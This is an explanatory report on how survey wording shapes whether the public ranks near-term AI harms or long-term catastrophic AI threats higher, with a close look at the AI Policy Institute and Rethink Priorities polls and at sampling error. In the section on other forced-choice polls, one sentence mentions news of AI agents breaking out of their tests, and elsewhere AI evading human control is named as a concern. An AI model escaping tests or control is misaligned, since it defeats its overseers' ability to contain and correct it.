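# Do people worry more about near-term or long-term AI threats? How survey wording changes the answer

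## Known harms, unknown threats and what a stable preference would be

Opinion research on artificial intelligence (AI) covers two broad kinds of threat. Near-term harms are those AI is already causing or is about to cause, such as misinformation, biased decisions, and loss of privacy and jobs. Long-term threats are possible catastrophes from more powerful future AI, up to human extinction. Pollsters and academics have measured which kind worries people more in several ways, with conflicting results. When the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, asked voters directly to choose in 2024, a majority picked the unknown and more dangerous threats over the known and weaker ones. Experiments published in 2025 found more concern about immediate harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that extinction was the weakest theme.

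Many people worry about both near-term and long-term threats. In an autumn 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that his first concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and then brought up *The Terminator*. If a survey made him choose, he would presumably pick jobs, and the results would not show his worry about killer robots.

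### Two camps of researchers

Researchers are also divided between known harms and unknown threats. AI safety and AI ethics took shape as fields from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI systems to practical use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that machines far more intelligent than people could turn out either very well or catastrophically, so work on controlling them has to start before they are built. Yudkowsky argued that any such machine built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Its researchers study systems already in use, asking who suffers from biased data and who is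 responsible for it.

The dispute is largely over attention and money. Critics of AI safety say that a focus on improbable disasters draws talent and funding away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch also objects that once somebody attaches a probability to human-level AI, policymakers start to treat a speculative assumption as a given. People on the safety side reply that fixing biased algorithms while ignoring uncontrollable AI is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The dispute became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected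 that the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected harm the industry was already causing.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, recount that episode and call the split a false binary because not everyone belongs to one side. AI security professionals and open-source developers, for example, fit neither stereotype. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups differ. Ethics researchers mostly think there is a negligible chance of uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future, while safety researchers think it will eventually be possible, and many of their other differences follow from this. Safety researchers also put more weight on the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, and ethics researchers on those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Both groups still distrust companies' commitment to responsible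 development and support many of the same rules.

Others had reached a similar view by considering policy. Viktoriya Krakovna, writing for the Future of Life Institute (2018), saw little competition between current and long-term concerns for funding or talent. She thought they did compete for media attention, but that current concerns could have nearly all of it. A later article in Lawfare called the choice between them a false one, because many of the regulatory steps against present harms are also first steps towards regulating more advanced systems.

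Publication counts show more separation between the two fields than hostility. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted 3,555 papers by how far each engages with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengagement and only 32 papers as radical confrontation. A language model did the first sorting and the two researchers checked a subset, so these shares may not be exact. Roytburg and Miller, working from 6,442 conference papers, found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one camp. Yet by their keyword count, 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects, which suggests that the camps are not sealed off from each other.

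If the choice between near-term and long-term threats is a false one, a survey question that forces it asks many respondents to make a comparison they would not have made themselves. Asking which should come first is still fair, because attention and public money are scarce. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend keeping the evaluation of particular risks separate from the politics of risk. Survey questions divide in much the same way, since respondents can give both threats a high rating when asked how dangerous each one is, but have to choose between them when asked which matters more.

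### Four differences under one label

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) identifies four differences that the terms "near-term" and "long-term" combine: when the harm comes, how certain it is, how severe it is and how powerful the AI behind it is. Each is a matter of degree, and the table gives its two ends and a made-up pair of poll options meant to vary only that difference.

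| Difference | Near-term end | Long-term end | Options that vary mainly this |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the harm comes | Now or very soon | Far in the future | Job losses this year, or equal job losses in 20 years |
| How certain it is | Well understood | Speculative | A harm that experts have documented, or one of equal size that they dispute |
| How severe it is | Any scale | Very large scale | An AI failure that closes one hospital, or one that closes every hospital |
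| How powerful the AI is | Today's systems | Far more advanced systems | Fraud with today's chatbots, or the same fraud with an AI cleverer than any human |

Even these pairs don't completely separate timing from certainty, since most readers will assume that a harm 20 years off is also less certain. Prunkl and Whittlestone make the same point about research, saying that anyone who wants to work on the largest possible harms may have to accept more speculation.

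Experts also switch between the four. Prunkl and Whittlestone note that Miles Brundage, in a career guide to AI policy, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is already dealing with, and long-term issues by how powerful the AI is. They also describe how the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in reply that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its arriving soon. Poll respondents can switch between meanings in the same way. Someone who picks near-term harms may think a catastrophe is distant, think it is unlikely, or care more about people alive today, but the poll records the same answer in each case.

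Some threats don't fit neatly into either bundle. Algorithms in use today could entrench inequality for generations, which would be a long-term effect of present technology. Bristow and colleagues add that bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future, while failures of control may do serious damage within a decade, if they have not already. So "long-term" works better as a name for catastrophic threats from more powerful AI than as a description of when they might occur. By October 2026 the Los Angeles Times was calling the danger that AI might evade human control an increasingly pressing concern.

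A poll can vary one of the four differences or all of them. If people must choose between known, weaker harms and unknown, more dangerous ones, the choices differ in both certainty and severity. A majority for the unknown harms therefore doesn't show which of these differences, if either, people responded to.

### How pollsters put the question

A forced-choice question asks people to pick one of two opposed positions, with or without a "don't know" option. An example is "Should the government worry more about biased AI today or about losing control of AI later?" Pew Research Center also uses the term for a list in which people answer yes or no to every item instead of ticking all that apply.

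An agree/disagree item asks people to accept or reject a single statement without offering an alternative. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions*, count the format among the most common in the social and medical sciences. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) used it to ask 1,800 Americans about four AI threats: job losses, loss of control over our lives, military escalation and existential danger. The last item read "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity." The researchers combined the four answers into one score, which averaged 5.15 on a scale of 1 to 7. People who worried about one threat tended to worry about the others (Cronbach's alpha was 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect consistency), which fits poorly with a public divided between near-term and long-term worries.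 But the format may explain part of this consistency. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, some respondents, more often the less educated and less informed, tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Pew recommends offering a choice between alternative statements, and reports that the two formats gave very different results in one of its experiments.

In a rating, people judge each threat separately on a scale, as in the Associated Press poll, and two threats can tie at the top. In a ranking, people put threats in order, answering questions such as "Which worries you most, deepfakes, job losses or loss of control?" Pollsters also build rankings from ratings. Chapman University's fear survey asks Americans how much various things frighten them, then lists those fears in order. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported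 AI "harming the political process" at No. 3 and AI "hurting the economy" at No. 7, with AI replacing people at work further down the top 25. Such a list compares averages, so the people surveyed may not have weighed No. 3 against No. 7 themselves.

A no-opinion option is an answer choice such as "don't know" or "not sure". *Support for AI Development* (2024) reports that when the researchers Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans in 2018 how much they supported or opposed developing AI, 10% said they did not know and another 28% neither supported nor opposed it. Without those two options, these people would have had to respond some other way.

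An order effect occurs when earlier questions change how people answer later ones. A question about extinction might make job losses seem minor by comparison, or it might make AI in general seem worse. Pew has measured effects in both directions on other subjects. In December 2008, 88% of Americans who had just been asked to rate George W. Bush's performance as president said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

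In a split-sample experiment, randomly chosen groups get different versions of a question within the same survey. NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) calls this design a split ballot. Because the groups are random, a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the wording. The Centre for the Governance of AI ran an experiment of this kind, asking 2,000 people whether society should carefully manage "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots", depending on their group. Agreement was similar across the three wordings. If wording made no difference, gaps this large would still appear about one time in seven (p = 0.146).

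### Three senses of stability

In the simplest sense, a preference is stable if the same side wins whatever the wording. In January 2002, Pew asked half a sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and domestic policy won by 52% to 34%. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with the more concrete "the war on terrorism", that option won by 52% to 33%. A similar reversal could happen if one pollster writes "future risks" and another writes "AI that kills everyone".

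In a stricter sense, a preference is stable only if the percentage stays the same across wordings. Few opinions would meet that standard. In 2005, 51% of Americans favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but only 44% favoured letting doctors "assist" them "in committing suicide". A large change in the percentage can leave the majority view the same, as when support falls from 80% to 55%, while a small change can reverse it, as when support falls from 51% to 49%. Direction matters most for the question of which AI threat comes first, so a preference counts as stable here if its direction stays the same under reasonable changes of wording and answer options, even if its size changes.

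Stability can also mean that the same person gives the same answer later, which group totals cannot show. If 60% of a group choose long-term threats in January and 60% do so again in June, everyone may have given the same answer twice. But up to 80% could have changed their answer, if the other 40% switched to long-term threats and an equal number switched away from them. The weekly survey in *Support for AI Development* ran for 82 weeks, and average support for AI never fell below the midpoint of the scale. Public support was steady in that sense, but the average does not show how steady any one person's support was.

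To find out whether a preference is stable, researchers have to question the same people again, in what pollsters call a panel. The AIMS survey on AI and sentience, the subject of *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), excludes earlier participants from later waves, so it can track changes in the public as a whole but not in individuals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), researchers asked the same people questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study, twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between first and second answers averaged 0.81, ranging from 0.70 on race and immigration to 0.90 on suicide.

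A correlation below 1 does not have to mean that people changed their minds. It is the product of two quantities:

correlation between the two answers = reliability × true stability

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people rather than noise, such as a careless click. True stability can be at most 1, so the correlation between the two rounds of answers should not exceed the reliability. In this study, the correlation on public spending was 0.76, above an earlier reliability estimate of 0.64. The researchers infer that opinions hardly shifted in two weeks, and that memory of the first answer or the online format pushed the figures up. The study covered old, familiar topics, so it doesn't establish whether people are as consistent about the threats from AI.

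### When two polls disagree

In mid-September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) names Politico as the poll's source. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in its headline that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The difference of about six points may not come from asking about "concern" rather than "risk", because these were separate polls reported two weeks apart.

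The two figures are not enough to support that conclusion. They come from different samples, and two random samples of 1,000 people can differ by up to about four points through chance alone. The polls came out two weeks apart, and news in between may have affected answers. They also have different sponsors and may have recruited respondents and weighted their answers differently. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, warn that results on AI depend heavily on sampling, timing and how the question frames the subject.

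Identical wording would not remove the problem, because polling organisations get different results even when they ask the same population the same question. These differences are known as house effects, and *The Importance of House Effects for Repeated Public Opinion Surveys* dates their recognition to work by Tom W. Smith in 1978 and 1982. Sponsors can also matter a good deal. In *How to rig a polling average*, Morris found that polls he marked as partisan, from eight firms, were 9 points more favourable to President Trump on net approval (approval minus disapproval) than other polls in the same month.

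Still, wording is sometimes the most likely explanation. In 2025 Ipsos found Americans nearly split on whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned about AI than excited. The newsletter Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, repeated one of the two polls with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers, and concluded that people had different things in mind when they read "AI". That explanation is plausible, but the exercise was small. A stronger test would split one sample at random and ask each half one of the two questions, on the same days and under the same sponsor. The same design would suit a comparison of "concern" and "risk".

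## The poll that asked voters to choose between known and unknown threats

In question 13 of a survey run on web panels on 3 May, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,053 Americans to choose between known and unknown threats from AI. Everyone got the same wording. Of the respondents, 53% chose "more dangerous but unknown threats", 19% chose "weaker but known threats", and 28% said they didn't know.

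AIPI almost certainly ran the survey in 2024, though the published results leave out the year. It weighted the sample to match the 2020 presidential vote, which suggests it ran the survey before the November 2024 election. The result of question 12 also matches that of a similar question from May 2024. In question 12, 66% said that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors mattered more than giving everyone the benefits of AI. When AIPI asked something very similar on 18 May 2024, days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, 66% again put reducing misuse first, according to AIPI's *Americans Concerned About ChatGPT-4o Launch, Support Federal Legislation*. AIPI's media page lists no press release about the 3 May survey, so the institute apparently never publicised the result.

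### What respondents read

Respondents read that policymakers disagreed about whether to regulate "near term weaker threats from AI or dangerous but unknown threats". AIPI then summarized each side's argument in a few sentences and asked where regulation should focus.

| Part of the question | Known threats | Unknown threats |
|---|---|---|
| Answer label | "Weaker but known threats" | "More dangerous but unknown threats" |
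| Main argument | AI already causes problems "from misinformation to bias" | "The biggest dangers of AI are ahead of us" and could be catastrophic |
| Criticism of the other side | Trying to deal with unknown problems is "a fool's errand" | None |
| Remedy | None | "Stringent safety checks before release" |

AIPI described the known threats as weaker and the unknown ones as more dangerous, so respondents had no way to say which they considered more severe. Someone who thought biased hiring software would do more damage than any future AI had no accurate option, because choosing to tackle bias also meant calling it the weaker threat. People who accepted the labels had to decide whether greater danger made up for greater uncertainty, and most of those who chose thought it did. They might not have called the unknown threats more dangerous on their own.

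The options also differ in other ways. In the final question, AIPI added "today" to the known threats and "in the future" to the unknown ones, and the case for the unknown side refers to "future models". The two answers therefore differ in all four ways that Prunkl and Whittlestone describe: timing, certainty, severity and the power of the AI.

The case for the known side is also weaker. It includes the claim that "we can only regulate problems that exist today", which is easy to reject, since governments make companies test new medicines before selling them. The "fool's errand" remark could have pushed answers either way. Some readers may have agreed that regulating the unknown is pointless, while others may have disliked the sneer. But the call for safety checks before release counters the remark, because such checks can catch dangers that nobody has identified yet. AIPI also introduced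 the fool's errand argument with "They claim", but presented the lines about rapid progress, catastrophe and safety checks without attribution, so they read like facts.

Those safety checks may account for some of the 53%. In the survey of 18 May, 77% told AIPI that the government should mandate safety testing for powerful models instead of leaving it to the companies. Voters who liked the idea of testing could choose only one option in question 13 that included it. A fairer version would have included a policy in the option about known threats too, such as audits of hiring software or labels on political adverts made with AI.

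The question might also have mentioned jobs. AIPI's examples of known threats were misinformation and bias, but in question 8 of the same survey, 70% said that AI's biggest effect would be to destroy good jobs, and 30% said it would be to create economic growth. Leaving out a harm that so many respondents expected probably reduced the share who chose known threats.

Question 13 was about regulation, and people can worry most about one threat while wanting the government to concentrate on another. A parent might worry most about deepfakes of her daughter but still want regulators to focus on future models, perhaps because she thinks existing law covers deepfakes. The question also had no "both" option, so anyone who wanted both had to choose one or answer "don't know".

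The questions just before question 13 may also have influenced the answers. Question 9 was about Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing. Question 10 said that terrorists could use powerful US models for cyber and biological attacks, and question 11, on open-source models, mentioned bad actors building biological weapons and spreading propaganda. Question 12 asked respondents to choose between stopping bad actors and sharing the benefits of AI. These questions gave people vivid examples of what "more dangerous but unknown threats" might mean. Propaganda would have reminded them of misinformation, but none of the four questions mentioned bias. The order effect probably favours the unknown side, but we can't tell how large it was because AIPI reported no comparison group that answered question 13 first.

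### The numbers

The table gives the answers by party, in per cent. The last two rows are calculations from AIPI's figures.

| | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous but unknown threats | 53 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Weaker but known threats | 19 | 17 | 17 | 24 |
| Don't know | 28 | 31 | 32 | 19 |
| Lead of the unknown threats, in points | 34 | 35 | 33 | 33 |
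| Unknown threats among those who chose | 74 | 75 | 75 | 70 |

Republicans were the group most likely to choose the unknown threats, at 57%, but they were also the most likely to choose the known threats, because fewer of them said "don't know". The unknown threats led by almost the same margin in every group, and among people who chose a side, Republicans were slightly less likely than the others to choose them. The subgroups are small enough that a five-point gap could easily be chance.

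Of the 72% of voters who picked a side, 74% chose the unknown threats (53% of all voters). Applying that 74% to everyone assumes the undecided would split the same way, which is a generous assumption for the unknown side. But even if AIPI had removed the "don't know" option and every undecided voter had chosen the known threats, the unknown threats would still have led by 53% to 47%.

Whether sampling error could overturn either lead depends on how precise the survey was. AIPI gave a margin of error of ±4.9 points. Pollsters usually quote the margin for a result near 50%, at 95% confidence, and for a simple random sample of n people it is:

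margin of error = 0.98 / √n

A margin of 0.049 gives √n = 20, so n = 400. This effective sample size is the number of people a simple random sample would need to match the weighted survey's precision. A simple random sample of 1,053 people would have had a margin of ±3.0 points. AIPI's survey was less precise because weighting counts some people several times over to make up for groups the panel lacks, so the result depends more heavily on a few individuals. This was normal for AIPI's national polls. *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI*, also by AIPI, had 1,114 respondents and a margin of ±5.1 points, which implies an effective sample of about 370.

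The margin on a lead is wider than the margin on a single percentage, because when one side gains a vote the other often loses one. If the two shares are a and b, it is:

margin on the lead = 1.96 × √[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n]

With an effective sample of 400, the margin of error on the lead is about 7.6 points for a 53% to 19% result, so the 34-point lead could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 42 points. For a 53% to 47% result, the margin is about 9.8 points, so the 6-point lead could be as high as 16 points, or the known threats could be ahead by 4.

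It is also uncertain whether a majority of all voters would choose the unknown threats. The poll found 53%, but with a margin of error of 4.9 points, the true share could be as low as 48%. It is safer to say that far more people chose the unknown threats than the known ones.

These margins cover only random sampling error and are calculated as if the weighted panel were a random sample. People who join web panels may differ from other voters in ways that weighting by education, race and past vote doesn't correct. For instance, they may be more comfortable with technology.

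### Misinformation rules without a rival

A month later AIPI found much more support for dealing with a known harm. Its *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports a survey of 1,481 voters from 1 to 5 June. The year is probably 2024, because the release refers to the Senate's AI roadmap, which senators published that May. 70% of voters supported regulations to prevent AI misinformation and 7% opposed them. In the May poll only 19% had chosen known threats, and AIPI's first example of those was misinformation.

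The two results are compatible. In June, voters could support misinformation rules without giving anything up, whereas in May, choosing the known threats meant voting against a focus on the more dangerous ones. If voters held the same views in both months, at least 46% chose the unknown threats without opposing misinformation rules (the 53% who chose the unknown threats minus the 7% who opposed the rules). So most people who chose the unknown threats probably gave misinformation second place when AIPI made them choose, rather than rejecting action on it.

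The parties also look different in the two polls. Democrats were more likely to support misinformation rules, by 80% to 59% of Republicans. In the May question, Republicans were the group most likely to choose the known threats, at 24% compared with 17% of Democrats. Someone who saw only the May figures might wrongly conclude that Republicans were keener to regulate misinformation.

An option's support in a forced choice can depend heavily on the alternative. In June 2026 AIPI asked 1,007 likely US voters to compare policies for the most advanced AI, two at a time. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a ban on more powerful AI got 21% against mandatory safety standards and 63% against no regulation. Neither figure measures overall support for a ban, and the 19% for known threats has the same limitation. Rules on misinformation and bias would presumably have won easily against, say,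 a policy of doing nothing until 2030.

An earlier AIPI survey, conducted in March, gives some reason to doubt that people always put the most severe danger first. AIPI described AI models that had both a benefit and a dangerous use, then asked whether companies should develop them freely, slowly under regulation, or never. For a model that could help people live longer but also design more powerful biological weapons, 33% said never. That share was 51% for a model that could write elegantly but also send scam emails, and 63% for one that could make beautiful art but also child pornography.

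More people wanted to rule out the model that could send scam emails than the one that posed a bioweapons risk, even though scam emails are a far smaller danger. But the benefits differed too. Longer life is worth more risk than elegant prose, so many respondents may have thought the bioweapons more dangerous and still wanted the medicine. The comparison can't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the benefit, but it does show that people don't always respond most strictly to the more severe threat when they also have benefits to weigh.

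### AIPI's stake in the answer

AIPI is openly an advocacy organisation. Daniel Colson founded it to push for oversight that would reduce "potential catastrophic risks posed by AI", and it describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about the technology. It says much of the public discussion has been about jobs, and it wants to concentrate on policies to prevent catastrophe and extinction. It also sees itself as an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion". A majority choosing unknown and more dangerous threats is the result an organisation with these aims would hope for.

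That interest could explain why AIPI asked the question and why it gave the unknown side both the stronger label and the only remedy. It could also affect how AIPI reports its findings. The June release describes a question that "forced voters to choose" among four approaches to regulation, but reports 80% support for mandatory safety measures and 24% for letting companies regulate themselves. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have supported both.

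Sponsorship is still a poor reason to dismiss the result altogether. AIPI's aims could affect the answers only through choices such as wording, sample and question order, which critics can examine. Morris found a 9-point gap between partisan and other polls on Trump's net approval, which gives a rough idea of how large the bias might be. A bias of that size would cut AIPI's 34-point lead to 25 points, but it would turn the worst-case lead of 6 points into a deficit. Sponsor effects could also be larger on an unfamiliar subject than on approval of a president everyone knows.

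Polling on California's Senate Bill 1047 provides a partial check on AIPI's wording. The bill would have required developers of large AI models to follow safety protocols and undergo audits. In a July poll, AIPI (2024) told voters that the bill's opponents accused its supporters of "fear mongering". This resembles the "fool's errand" remark, and in both cases AIPI attributed the insult to the side it disagreed with. *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that 59% supported the bill and 20% opposed it.

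After criticism of polls like this one, AIPI wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. The new version dropped the insult and presented opponents as arguing that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI, which they considered essential for competition and safety research. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill in September and 25% opposed it. That lead of 37 points was down from 39, so a critic's help with the wording made little difference here. Other wording could still reverse the result. A poll that August which stressed the risk of companies leaving California found more opposition than support.

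The joint poll also included a choice similar to the one in May. AIPI gave voters further arguments from both sides, and the opponents' case included the view that AI legislation should focus on current harms. Voters sided with the supporters by 54% to 28%. This mildly supports the May result, since a critic had helped with the questions and current harms weren't described as weaker in the summary of the opponents' case. But that case also covered the concentration of power and the view that long-term risks were a matter for national government, so voters could have taken either side for reasons unrelated to the timing of the harm.

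### Other polls that force a choice

AIPI's poll question appears to be the only published one that makes the public choose between known, weaker threats and unknown, more dangerous ones, though another may exist, especially outside the United States. Several other polls force a choice about AI, but between different options.

The closest question comes from a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, which asked Americans whether they were more concerned about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or about autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity. Of those polled, 52% chose human misuse and 33% chose autonomous agents, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that neither would happen. Both options involve harm to humanity, so neither is labelled as the weaker threat, and more people chose the more familiar one. This doesn't necessarily contradict AIPI's finding, because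 a person could choose human misuse here and unknown threats in AIPI's poll for the same reasons. Human misuse includes terrorists with biological weapons, which AIPI's respondents had just read about and may have counted among the more dangerous threats. Autonomous agents were also hardly unknown by September 2026, after a summer of news about agents that had broken out of their tests.

Respondents in other polls had to choose between safety and competition. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 US adults, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23% said it was more important for the country to stay ahead (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In a 2024 US poll, 43% chose staying at the technological frontier and 35% chose responsible development, but the responsible option required accepting that countries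 like China might take the lead (Dupont, Ali and colleagues' *What does the public think about AI?*, 2024). That condition may explain the difference, but so could more than two years of AI news. Neither poll measured which threat people would put first.

An open-ended question that asks for a single worry also makes people choose. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 wrote an answer (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (about 11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

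These figures can't be compared directly with AIPI's, because the respondents were specialists, fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and the question was about worry instead of regulation. An open question also spreads answers across many categories. Alignment and control, which is closely related to existential risk, had its own category with 4%, and no single worry came near a majority. Still, very few people named future threats when the question didn't describe them as the more dangerous ones. To learn how much such a contrast affects the public's answers, a pollster has to ask about the same concern with and without it, as the research organisation Rethink Priorities did for AI ethics.

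## Concern for AI ethics, asked with and without a contrast to speculative risks

Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, tested two versions of a statement about AI ethics in its Pulse survey of US adults. The shorter version expressed concern about problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations. The longer one also put ethical problems ahead of more speculative harms. On a scale from -3 to +3, agreement averaged 1.4 for the shorter version and 1.0 for the longer one, so people agreed less when the statement ranked one kind of threat above another.

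### One survey, two ethics statements

The second wave of Pulse ran from February to April 2025 with about 5,600 respondents. Roughly half of them (2,818) rated several views about AI, one at a time. All of them rated a statement about severe danger and another about speeding up AI development, but each saw only one of the two ethics statements. The table gives the researchers' label for each statement, a summary of it and its average rating.

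| Label | Gist of the statement | Who rated it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Algorithmic bias, privacy violations and similar issues are a concern | Half the group | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | Advanced AI could endanger humanity, which calls for research, regulation or even a pause | Everyone | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation | Issues such as algorithmic bias should get more focus than speculative harms | The other half | 1.0 |
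| AI acceleration | Development should speed up to gain the benefits, instead of focusing on risks | Everyone | -0.3 |

Near-term harms rank first if we compare the danger statement with the shorter ethics statement, but long-term threats do if we compare it with the longer one. Both gaps are only 0.2 points, but the choice of ethics statement changes the answer to which threat worries people more.

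It is fairer to compare the danger statement with the shorter statement, because neither played down the other kind of threat. But the danger statement also called for action, including a possible pause, so someone who feared a catastrophe but thought a pause would let China get ahead might have rated it lower. Others may have rated it higher because they liked the idea of regulation more than they feared the danger. A lead of 0.2 points is too small to rule out either effect as the cause.

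### What a drop of 0.4 can show

The difference between the two ethics statements is better evidence, since it comes from a split-sample experiment. Chance is an unlikely explanation. With about 1,409 people in each half, the margin of error on the difference between two averages is:

margin = 1.96 × √[(s₁² + s₂²) / 1,409]

Here s₁² and s₂² are the variances, which measure how widely the answers to each statement spread. They would be largest if every respondent had picked either -3 or +3, which would make them 9 − 1.4² = 7.04 and 9 − 1.0² = 8.00 and the margin 0.20. If adjusting the sample to match the population reduced precision as much as weighting did in AIPI's poll, the margin would rise to 0.33. That is still below 0.4, and real answers would be much less extreme.

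The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the averages don't show how many people answered differently or by how much. The average would fall by 0.4 if many people liked the statement a little less, with four in ten answering one step lower, such as "somewhat agree" instead of "agree". It would fall by the same amount if a small group rejected the comparison outright, with one person in ten moving four steps, from +2 to -2.

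The comparison also turned an expression of concern into a claim about priorities. A nurse who worries about both biased diagnostic software and AI-designed viruses could agree strongly with the shorter statement but reject the longer one because she doesn't want to rank the two. A man who thinks only the viruses matter much might also reject the longer statement. So the drop in agreement shows that some people who accept the concern don't accept the priority, but not that they would put future threats first.

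Some respondents may have found the longer statement harder to understand. Eileen Yam of Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, that Pew takes care to ask the public about high-level attitudes and wouldn't use the term "algorithmic bias". On some of Pew's questions about AI, around a fifth of people say they are not sure. Respondents unsure what a speculative harm is might well choose an answer nearer the middle of the scale, which would lower the average even if their views about catastrophe played no part.

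The comparison lowered support for the ethics statement, but we don't know whether people dislike comparisons in general or this one in particular. Rethink Priorities could have helped answer this by splitting the danger statement too, and asking half the respondents whether severe future dangers should get more focus than ethical problems. If that comparison also lowered the average by 0.4 points, the danger statement would fall to 0.8, below the 1.0 for "Ethics over speculation". Near-term harms would then lead by 0.2 points with or without a comparison. A smaller drop could put long-term threats ahead in the version with the comparison.

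Even with the comparison, people on average agreed that ethics should come first, whereas only 19% in AIPI's poll chose the known threats. Differences in the questions may explain this. AIPI called the known threats "weaker", while the comparison in Pulse described future harms as "speculative", which makes them easier to set aside. AIPI also had people choose between the two views, whereas people in Pulse could agree with "Ethics over speculation" and then agree just as strongly that AI might endanger humanity.

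### Agreeing with both sides of the dispute

Many of them did. Rethink Priorities' full report, *Pulse*, gives a correlation of 0.49 between the danger statement and the statement putting ethics first in the first wave (July to September 2024). This is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two statements put respondents in the same order from least to most agreement, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and -1 if they are opposite. If the public were split like the researchers in the two camps, the correlation should be negative, because people who feared a takeover by AI would resent being told to focus on bias, and people who cared about bias would dismiss the idea of a takeover.

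The think tank argues that answers to both statements reflect a broad concern about AI, which the public doesn't divide up as advocates do. The split in the second wave supports this, because both ethics statements correlated positively with the danger statement. The correlation was higher for the ethics statement without the comparison, so the comparison separated the two concerns somewhat, but didn't make them opposed.

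Agreeing with both isn't necessarily inconsistent either. Someone may believe that advanced AI could endanger humanity but that biased software should get attention first. Other respondents may have agreed with the first half of the statement, that ethical problems matter, and paid little attention to the second.

### Concern, or a habit of agreeing?

The positive correlation could also arise because all of these are agree/disagree items. People who tend to agree with any statement would rate both danger and ethics highly, even if they had no views on AI.

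The acceleration statement gives a partial check, because people who agree with everything would agree with it too. Its correlation in the first wave was -0.34 with the danger statement and -0.18 with the statement putting ethics first. These negative figures put a limit on how much the habit can explain. Suppose it has nothing to do with people's opinions and accounts for the same share, c, of the variation in answers to every statement. It then adds c to every correlation. Real opinions have to produce the rest, and they can contribute at most 1 − c in either direction. For danger and acceleration to end up at -0.34, opinions must contribute −(0.34 + c), so:

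0.34 + c ≤ 1 − c, and therefore c ≤ 0.33

On these assumptions, a habit of agreeing with everything could explain at most 0.33 of the 0.49, so something else must explain at least 0.16. The habit's true effect is probably well below 0.33, because an effect that large would require people's real opinions on danger and acceleration to be exact opposites.

The check doesn't rule out a narrower habit of agreeing with anything that sounds worried. A person with that habit would agree with both risk statements but have no inclination to agree with the cheerful one about acceleration, which is roughly the pattern in the data. The best evidence against this explanation comes from a question that didn't ask people to agree with a statement. Pulse also asked how much people worried about AI's impact on their lives and on society, with answers from "Not at all" to "Nearly all the time". In the second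 wave, people who said they worried more also tended to agree more with each of the risk statements.

That worry is fairly mild, though. In the second wave, 56% said they worried only a little bit or not at all, even though the average respondent agreed with all three risk statements. It is easy to agree that something is dangerous, and many people who do evidently don't think about it much.

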